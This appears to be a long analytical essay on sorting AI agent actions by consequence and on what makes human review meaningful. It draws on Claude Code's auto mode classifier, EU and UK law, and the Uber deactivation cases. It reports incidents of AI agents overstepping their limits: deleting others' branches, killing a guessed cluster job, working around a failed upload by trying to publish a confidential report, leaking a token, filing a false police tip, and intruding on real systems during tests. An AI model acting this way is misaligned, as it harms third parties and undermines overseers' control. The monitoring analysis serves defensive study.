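A classifier could have detected from the command that the branches were remote, and the server's records would have shown who else had worked on them. But neither the command nor the records would have shown what the user meant by "old" or whether the request included branches on the server. The agent would have settled both points by sending the user one message.

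When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had let through, it found that the checking model had usually detected the danger, so more technical knowledge would not have solved this problem. The model mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history on the server.

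### Guessed details

Another user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. The user did not say which job, so the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

Anthropic reports only that the agent tried to end a job that could have belonged to someone else, not that a colleague lost any work. If the agent had guessed wrong, it might have ended a calculation that had been running for three days.

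The instruction specified the action but not the target. Classifying the deletion would have required knowing who owned the chosen job and whether the user had other jobs running. Clusters normally record owners, so software could have blocked the deletion of anyone else's job without interpreting the request. But if the user had three jobs with similar names, the owner's name would not have shown which one to cancel.

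Sometimes the request is enough to show that an agent's action goes too far. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes someone asking the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control over the whole account, and auto mode stopped it. Comparing the request with the role's permissions was enough to reveal the mismatch.

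### A fallback after failure

In another case inside the company, Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the second attempt and asked the user what to do next, so the report did not leak.

It would have been correct to classify this task as routine at the start, because the first plan was harmless and the agent replaced it only after an error that nobody had predicted. Classifying the new plan correctly required knowing that the new site was public and that the company had not cleared the report for publication. The cause of the failed upload was irrelevant, because a broken drive does not justify publishing a confidential report.

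Most of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 also followed an obstacle. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's term for this, "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

If a company made its agent stop and ask after every failed step, it would bring back the frequent requests that cause approval fatigue, because agents run into missing files and slow servers all the time and most retries are harmless. A narrower rule would require a fresh check only when the replacement step used a different destination, account or permission. The agent could then try the same drive five times without asking, but it would have to ask before switching to a public website.

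### Where the data goes

An agent can also choose a risky destination even when nothing has failed beforehand. In one logged case, Claude Code was going to share a script to get help debugging it and prepared a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing code online. Auto mode blocks such commands because the user may consider the contents confidential. Anthropic does not report that the script was posted.

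Posting the same script to the team's private code repository would have been an ordinary part of the job. As a safeguard, auto mode now looks up whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code to it, since that distinguishes a routine upload from a leak.

Uploading data to a private destination can also be a mistake. The log also records that the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal compute cluster. A token works like a password, so other people with access to that part of the cluster might have been able to use the engineer's account. Anthropic mentions no misuse. A check based only on whether the destination was internal would have allowed the upload, so the classifier also has to recognise what the file contains.

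A correct check can become outdated. Suppose an agent uploads customer names to a private repository on Monday, and the team makes the repository public on Friday. Monday's check was correct, but somebody has to check again on Friday, when the consequential action is a change of settings and the agent may not be involved.

### Mistaken context

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In an automated test, Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page described the murder and had a form for public tips.

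According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Invented details that would be a normal way to try out a form on a practice website amount to a false statement to investigators on a live police site.

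The model's instructions had not anticipated a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A made-up tip deletes nothing and costs no money, so the list did not cover it.

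Classifying the submission correctly would have required knowing that the form belonged to a real police department and that the model had no information about the case. Forbidding all forms would have been simpler, but search boxes are often forms too, so the model could have done little on many pages. An instruction might not have been enough anyway. Fortune reports a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

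The website's tip system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police centre that vets such information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests.

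Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and the other cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact but said this did not make the conduct less serious. Their objection is strong, because Anthropic did not control the spam filter, and a more convincing tip might have got through.

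The delay also made the action less reversible. Withdrawing a false tip takes one phone call, but only someone who knows about the tip can make that call. Nobody at Anthropic knew about it for 72 days, and if a detective had followed it up in August, no later correction could have recovered the hours spent on it.

Mistaken context has led to more serious effects in cybersecurity tests, although these are not basic tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online, so an exercise in breaking into simulated servers became an intrusion into real ones. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes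 the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

A classifier that read only the test instructions would have made the same mistake as the model. It also needed independent information about whether the test computer could reach the internet, which an engineer could have checked before the exercise began.

These incidents were also discovered late. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 test records, missed one from January 2026, which staff identified only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no further cases as severe. This suggests that such incidents are few, but the scan came too late to help the organisation affected in January.

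### Someone else acts on the output

An agent may also only write text that a person then follows. The documented example comes from a simulation, so nobody was harmed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, told to "do the right thing", found that a new AI model appeared to have failed a safety test. After a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected its concerns, Claude helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing methods.

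Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour". In a real company, the employee acting on the advice might have leaked confidential documents or exposed a genuine danger. To tell these apart, a classifier would have needed to know whether the allegation was true and what she planned to do with the advice, and the agent's text contained neither fact.

More ordinary advice raises the same problem. Suppose a manager asks the office assistant to summarise a software contract. The assistant's only tool call is to open the document, but its summary gives the cancellation deadline as 30 June instead of 3 June. The error wouldn't matter to a colleague who only wants to know what the software does, but the manager relies on the date, misses the deadline and commits the company to another year at €40,000.

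SCHUFA's credit scores gained legal weight in a similar way, because banks relied on them. But a bank receives thousands of scores for one known purpose, while an office assistant may produce summaries for dozens of purposes without being told about most of them. The company could make the assistant quote the relevant clause beside every deadline. The manager could then spot the error, although someone in a hurry might not look.

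### Classifying the task, the tool or the action

An organisation can place its threshold at three points in this process. Task-level classification gives the whole request one label before the agent starts. Tool-level classification gives each tool a fixed label, whatever the agent uses it for. State-dependent classification labels an action just before it runs, based on the current facts that determine its effect, such as who owns a file or who can read it.

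Labelling a whole task takes little effort because one judgement covers every tool call that follows, and a person can make that judgement carefully. It works when the request itself is consequential, as with "pay this invoice". It would have failed in most of the cases above because the requests were harmless on any ordinary reading. Treating every request to share a report as consequential would have caught the attempted publication, but it would also have interrupted everyone who shared reports on the internal drive.

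Once written, tool labels take almost no effort to apply and always give the same result. Claude Code uses them for tools that can only read or search files, and it may run those tools without a further check. It may also edit files in its current project, because developers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions.

General-purpose tools are much harder to label. A shell, which runs the commands a developer types, can list files or delete a database. If the company labels the shell as routine, the agent can delete the database without asking, but if it labels the shell as consequential, somebody has to approve every command that lists files. Auto mode therefore does not apply users' rules that approve all shell commands in advance.

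The same tool can also be used at very different scales. Stopping one faulty program is a normal repair. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units for running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Nobody could have distinguished these actions from the normal repair by a label on the tool for stopping processes.

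The same command can be routine or consequential depending on the state of the project, so only a check that accounts for that state can distinguish the two cases. For example, version-control software has a command that resets a project to its last saved version. The command destroys nothing if the developer has saved everything, but otherwise it can erase an afternoon's unsaved changes. Auto mode's classifier now receives the project's current status before the agent runs such a command.

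The extra accuracy takes time and computing power. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks with 40 tool calls each, every check takes two seconds, and 70% of the calls use tools on a safe list.

| What the company checks | Number of checks | Delay per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each task, once | 100 | 2 seconds |
| Each call outside the safe list | 1,200 | 24 seconds |
| Every call | 4,000 | 80 seconds |

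Combining a safe list with state-dependent checks, as Claude Code does, removes most of the delay in this example. The company then depends on the list being right. An agent can safely edit project files while the program is a draft, but if a shop's website updates its prices from one of those files, the edit may reach customers within seconds.

State-dependent checks also require somebody to connect the classifier to sources such as the repository's settings and the cluster's list of owners, and some of that information is confidential. The information can change between the check and the action, for instance if a colleague saves new work to a folder just before the agent deletes it.

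Giving the classifier everything the agent has read would create another risk, because a web page or file may contain text that an attacker planted to mislead AI models. Anthropic therefore shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but generally withholds the results of those calls. It also withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve a bad action.

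The request to cancel a job shows the drawback of this protection. If the user never gave a job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in the cluster's records or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and it has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a repository is public. Such facts are safer than the agent's account of them if the classifier gets them directly from the system that holds them.

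### How much checking is worthwhile

Most of what agents do is harmless and easy to undo, and only a small share of their actions are irreversible. An agent can even go well beyond its instructions without causing trouble. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in a program. Willison left the computer for a few minutes and returned to find the agent opening the page in one web browser and then another. Nobody had told it to use a browser, but closing the windows would undo what it had done.

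Figures from companies that use auto mode also suggest that serious problems are uncommon. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denied action. This figure does not measure danger, because the classifier may have blocked some harmless actions and missed some dangerous ones.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model graded the severity of the harm and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions are presumably much lower, because the sample included only sessions flagged as suspicious.

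A developer can reasonably rely on task labels, and on people to repair the occasional mistake, when the agent changes only a local copy of a program and the developer sees the result. This approach works badly when the effects fall on someone outside the session, such as the colleague whose branch has disappeared or the detective who reads a false tip. That person did not give the instruction and may not know that an agent was involved.

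The extra work of a state-dependent check is therefore easiest to justify when an action affects something outside the agent's own workspace, such as changing a shared server or sending a message to a stranger. Edits to a draft seldom need one. Companies can also make some of these outside actions easier to undo. If a server kept deleted branches for 30 days, misreading a request to clean up old branches would be only an inconvenience, and the company wouldn't need a classifier to interpret "old".

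## When human involvement counts as meaningful

When a gate stops payments or rejection letters, someone has to read them and decide whether they should go ahead. If that person approves everything unread, the gate delays them without protecting anyone.

Courts and regulators mostly ask whether reviewers had the power and knowledge to change an outcome. Anthropic has measured how often people stop a dangerous action when an agent asks for permission, and the results are poor.

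### The legal test

The EU's data-protection authorities set out the usual test in their joint guidelines on Article 22 (WP251). As Metikoš summarises it, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank trainee who understands a credit score but has no power to overrule it would fail this test, as would a branch manager who can overrule the score but doesn't know what it measures.

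The UK GDPR now uses a similar phrase, treating a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rules for the police, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same words and add that anyone assessing the involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. According to the ICO, this is because profiling is often so complex that reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge the result.

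Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If software rejects 1,000 job applicants and a manager checks 50 of the rejections, the other 950 are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either.

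The list does not mention time, which a reviewer needs to do any of these things. Suppose an official has seven hours a day for reviews, and a benefits file takes 20 minutes to read. The official can review 21 files a day. If the system sends 84, each gets five minutes, and the official can no longer make much use of their authority or training.

Reviewers may also have an incentive to agree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier advice from the regulator that reviewers must be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system. A bank might require its loan officers to justify every loan they grant against the score, but not the refusals that follow it. This would discourage officers from overriding the score even though they have the authority to do so.

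In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager's involvement would look much less meaningful if the last 300 flags had all led to warnings and nobody had asked those employees why they were late.

The guidance was not yet final in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). The ICO will draw on it for a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account.

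A separate chapter of the draft, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement comes before a decision takes effect and can mean that the decision is not solely automated. Intervention is a review that someone can request after a solely automated decision. The reviewer needs similar authority and training in both cases, but in an intervention must also consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, or up to three months if it is complex.

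In October 2024, the Dutch regulator also advised that authorities may use software to select people for closer examination without a specific law, provided that officials then assess the selected cases with "meaningful human intervention" (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The authorities must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. A tax office could let software choose which returns to examine, but it could not rely on this advice if its inspectors confirmed every suspicion without reading the returns. After a public consultation, the regulator announced practical guidance on such reviews in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

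### Uber's fraud reviewers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber had told all four that its decision was final, but had told only one of them what the alleged fraud was.

According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its software applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required the staff to look beyond the software's information for facts that could confirm or rule out fraud. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber said it investigated every case manually.

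On paper, this procedure would satisfy much of the ICO's later list. The lower court had accepted Uber's argument, but the appeal judges rejected it, finding that Uber had failed to show that the reviews were much more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers that includes an adviser to the drivers' lawyer.

Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. They also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had spoken to drivers after a temporary block and used those conversations to decide whether to make it permanent. They concluded that the three deactivations were solely automated and breached Article 22.

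The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the judges found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really been involved.

An interview is reasonable evidence of human involvement, but it can mislead. An employee can hold a ten-minute call after making up their mind, while two careful investigators might establish the truth from location records without calling anyone. But only Uber had the records of its investigations, so it was fair to expect it to produce them. A company that relies on human review therefore needs to record what its reviewers looked at and when they disagreed with the software. The ICO likewise tells organisations to record how a person was involved.

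In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million after finding that it had deactivated drivers without any human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

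Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. If so, a person eventually reviewed the most serious cases. But even a short suspension can cost a driver an evening's fares, and a later review cannot restore the missed trips.

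### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The Amsterdam judges had to infer from Uber's explanations whether its reviewers had thought about the cases. Anthropic tested reviewers' attention directly in an experiment it published in August 2026.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a custom test environment, where they had to approve or refuse commands. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

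The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
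| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall, perhaps because some dangerous commands look harmless to people and AI models alike.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue.

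The testers in the experiment had no project of their own to lose, so they may have approved commands that they would have refused on their own computers. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing in the test could do real damage.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that everyone notices about one such command in seven, or that one person in seven notices nearly all of them. An employer would want to know which, because training might help in the first case and choosing the right reviewers in the second. The decline in long sessions is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since it compares testers who saw the command early with different testers who saw it late. If people who click quickly also get through more requests, fatigue may explain only part of the decline.

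Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published no false-alarm rate for the experiment. That rate matters because a tester who refused every command would have scored 100% while getting no work done. Still, developers working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match auto mode, and the artificial setting is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

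### What users do with real requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but careful review could also produce a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a plan gives people more to have opinions about than a single command does. But they show that users read plans and are willing to refuse them.

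Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the setting that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. Asking for permission too often may therefore lead people to stop reviewing actions at all, rather than just review them inattentively.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval than in auto mode (6.3% against 2.4%), and this pattern held at every level of severity. But auto mode was still optional at the time, so its users may have differed from the others in experience or in the work they gave the agent.

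The result also depends on which sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged. If they had flagged twice as many sessions with manual approval, and all the extra ones were harmless, the share containing serious harm would have fallen from 6.3% to about 3.2%, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, without making anyone safer. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and auto mode judged the same commands.

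### Why more requests can mean less protection

The share of dangerous actions that a gate stops is *s* × *d*, where *s* is the share that reaches a reviewer and *d* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Lowering the significance threshold increases *s*, because fewer dangerous actions pass as routine. It also sends the reviewer more harmless requests, which can reduce *d*.

The experiment's figures show how lowering the threshold for human review could backfire. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands in a year. With a high threshold, 700 of them reach reviewers, who have seen few other requests that day and catch 17%, or 119. With a low threshold, all 1,000 reach reviewers, who have already seen more than 50 other requests that day and catch 5%, or 50.

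| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands that reach a reviewer | 700 | 1,000 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 17% | 5% |
| Dangerous commands stopped | 119 | 50 |

The low threshold stops fewer than half as many dangerous commands as the high one, even though it looks more cautious. It would do better only if reviewers caught at least 12% of the dangerous commands despite the extra requests. To choose a threshold sensibly, a company needs some idea of how its own reviewers respond to a heavier load.

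The same thing can happen in a benefits office. If the office sends more claims for review without hiring anyone, the official who has time for 21 files a day has to read each one less carefully. The claims that most need attention may then get less than they did under the higher threshold.

Hiring more reviewers would solve this problem but cost more. Sorting requests better can also help, because an employee who regularly finds a real problem has a reason to keep reading. If an employee had to approve every tool call the office assistant made, only one request in 100 would matter, compared with roughly one in seven after the imperfect check described earlier.

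A company can also ask users for one decision about a plan instead of 40 about separate steps. Users evidently look at plans more critically than at single steps, and a plan can reveal that steps that seem harmless one by one are risky together. But an agent may change its plan after an error, as Claude did when it tried to publish an internal report after a failed upload. Approval of the original plan should not cover a new recipient or destination.

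Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure", the systems that customers use. This is compatible with the evidence, because the experiment measured people answering one request among many. A company that asks an engineer to examine two important changes a week might get much better results, but nobody has yet measured the difference in a comparable experiment.

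### Measuring the quality of reviews

Asking organisations whether they check their AI systems' outputs reveals little about how thorough the checks are, because someone who glances at a score and someone who reads the whole file can both truthfully say yes. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight.

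The overturn rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If reviewers never wrongly overturn a correct decision, it equals the system's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. One figure cannot reveal both. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 decisions:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 20 | 200 |
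| Wrong decisions that reviewers correct | 10 | 20 |
| Overturn rate | 1% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 10 | 180 |

The second office's reviewers miss 90% of the errors, and the people affected are much worse off. These reviewers might still seem more independent, because they overturn twice as many decisions.

This ambiguity explains why the ICO can treat both frequent agreement and frequent disagreement as warning signs. In 2019 it advised that reviewers who routinely agree with a system, and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, may in effect be leaving the decisions to it. In its 2026 draft, it suggests that the system may be faulty if decisions are often reversed when people challenge them. Either reading can be right, but a manager needs other information to choose between them. If the manager sets a target for overturning decisions,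 reviewers can meet it by changing correct results.

Review time is better evidence that a review was token than that it was real. A reviewer who approves 20-page files in eight seconds each is not reading them, but a file that stays open for 15 minutes may only mean that the reviewer left the desk. A quick review can also be real, since an experienced reviewer may spot a forged payslip in seconds. Comparing times across cases is more useful, because someone who spends exactly as long on a complicated application as on a simple one may not be looking closely at either.

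An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting test cases it knows are wrong. Anthropic's experiment worked this way, and a benefits office could do the same by inserting made-up claims with known errors among the real ones. It should also insert unusual but correct claims, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects anything odd would get a perfect score.

The organisation needs many planted cases to learn much about one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 100 out of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%, but they have then spent time reviewing 200 made-up cases.

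Planted cases can also be too easy. Their designers include only errors they have thought of, and a real fraudster may use a different one. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, perhaps because invented claimants have no earlier correspondence, and become careful only when they see one. Frequent tests can also make reviewers more attentive than usual, so the measured rate will overstate their later performance if the organisation stops testing. If it keeps testing, the extra attention is a benefit.

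For decisions about people, an organisation could also give some real files to a second reviewer who cannot see the system's recommendation. Disagreement between the two reviewers would show where the recommendation might be influencing the first, although the second reviewer could be wrong. Together with planted cases, this would reveal far more than an overturn rate. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford both, but they can at least record the reasons for each decision and check whether those reasons mention anything the system did not supply.

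### Accountability and the right to be heard

Some also defend human review on grounds of accountability, without claiming that people make fewer mistakes. Rijo describes the purpose of Article 22 as keeping "a human answerable for outcomes that change lives". A driver who has lost an account can demand reasons from a manager, and the manager's superiors can discipline the manager for acting unfairly. The superiors can correct or switch off software, but they cannot hold it responsible.

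The other argument is about dignity. Someone who is about to lose their livelihood should be able to put their case to a person who can understand it, even if the result stays the same. The Uber drivers complained that they had no chance to give their views or contest the decision. Listening to them might also have led to better decisions. According to Euronext, Uber's systems suspected some drivers of taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, and a driver might have explained that the police had closed the road.

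In a survey cited by the ICO, 91% of British adults worried about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. This is a reason to take the loss of human involvement seriously, although it doesn't show that the involvement people want would be any good.

Greater accountability can reduce accuracy. If software would wrongly deactivate 1% of 10,000 honest drivers and human reviewers would wrongly deactivate 3%, insisting on human decisions would cost another 200 drivers their income, and it would be hard to argue that this respected their dignity.

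A company could instead let the software decide, while promising every driver a prompt hearing with someone who can reverse the decision. Only 100 drivers would then need a mistake corrected, and each could still hold a person to account. Accountability and dignity are therefore stronger arguments for a right to be heard than for having a person make the first decision. The hearing should come first when waiting for it would do lasting damage, for instance if the driver would miss a rent payment and lose their home.

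Neither argument supports a token review. If a company gives an employee 30 seconds to approve a driver's deactivation, the driver has not been heard, and the employee may take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to change. The manager who set the limit is a better person to hold responsible.

An agent's request to delete a folder of temporary files is different because no applicant or driver needs to be heard. The user's approval is mainly meant to prevent damage, so if an automated check prevents more damage, dignity is no reason to require the user's approval instead. The company still has to decide who is responsible if the check allows the deletion and a colleague loses their only copy of the files.

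## Sorting an agent's actions by consequence

Before an agent deletes a folder, a person or a program has to decide whether the deletion is routine. People can't check every tool call by hand, so developers leave most of the sorting to software. The simplest software compares each action with a list. Developers can also have a second AI model judge the action, or train the agent to recognise when it should ask. Researchers have tried to calculate an action's impact with a formula.

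### Lists of allowed and forbidden actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common way to combine lists of rules with human approval. The software checks each action first against rules that forbid actions, then against rules that allow them, and asks a person to approve any action that neither set covers.

The order in which software checks an agent's rules matters when two rules conflict. Suppose a company lets its AI office assistant pay existing suppliers without asking, but forbids payments to any account number that changed in the past 30 days. Both rules apply to a payment to a long-standing supplier whose account number has just changed. The software checks the prohibition first, so it blocks the payment.

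To write such rules, the company has to group actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Huang and Zhou point out that coarse groups block safe actions and fine ones take a lot of work to maintain. If "sending email" is a single group, the company must treat a lunch invitation like a message to every customer. If it instead distinguishes three kinds of recipient, four kinds of attachment and three sizes of mailing list, it has to decide on 36 combinations for email alone.

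In May 2025, OpenAI used coarse groups to sort tasks for Operator, an agent that worked on websites. Operator refused the highest-risk tasks, asked for confirmation before finalising transactions, and required the user to watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, even if the task was only to find a discount code.

Users who write their own lists tend to make them too permissive. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can also delete files. Someone who allows all Python scripts is probably thinking of a test they run often.

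### A second model that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a list for the easy cases and a second AI model, the classifier, for the rest. Anthropic divides tool calls into three levels:

| Level | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that cannot change anything | Reading files, searching text | Runs at once |
| Edits inside the project | Changing a source file | Runs at once |
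| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project | Goes to the classifier |

Users can add their own narrow rules to the first level, for example to let the agent run a program that formats code.

For everything else, the classifier applies more than twenty rules about what to block. They fall into four groups:

- destroying or leaking data, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal data outside the company
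- weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting something without good reason, such as running code copied from an outside project or sending data to a service the user never named
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by releasing changes directly to customers or altering jobs that the agent did not create

These rules classify an action by what it does rather than which tool does it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, the classifier treats the chain as one action, so a harmless first command does not cause a later deletion to be classified as routine.

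An action that matches a blocking rule may still go ahead. The classifier checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project's own files already require, and then checks what the user has said. It treats everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it does not permit the agent to change anything.

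A company can also configure the classifier to recognize the company's servers and services. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working, so it may treat an upload to the company's own storage as a leak.

The classifier works in two stages to save time and computing power. In the first, it decides whether to block an action without writing out any reasoning, and it is told to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If an action is blocked, the same model considers it again and reasons in writing before it decides.

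After a block, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands control back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session instead.

When an agent delegates work, an action that the user never requested can also appear authorized. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project, and the agent tells a second agent to delete every remote branch older than a month. A classifier that monitored only the second agent would find an explicit instruction to delete the branches, although no person gave it. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the first agent passes it on.

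Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar check called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sandbox, a closed area of the computer with limited access to the rest. Much of the sorting depends on whether a command stays inside the sandbox, where a mistake can do only limited damage. But an agent confined to a sandbox cannot send an invoice or update a website, and Anthropic notes that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

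### The classifier's error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for two sets of real actions from its staff's use of Claude Code: 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and 52 actions in which the agent, while trying to help, had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate (10,000 ordinary calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate (52 overreaching actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

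The second stage reviews only what the first stage flags, so it could only move the two rates in opposite directions. It released about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage would have blocked, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. The 17% figure represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It omits overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, but the experimenters had chosen commands that were clearly dangerous.

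Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from mistaking something the user had said for consent, sometimes the approval of a similar action earlier in the session. A person who lets an agent delete one test database has not necessarily agreed to let it delete another, which a colleague may be using.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It also tried hiding the user's messages and showing the classifier only the agent's tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the classifier needs the user's messages even though they are its main source of error.

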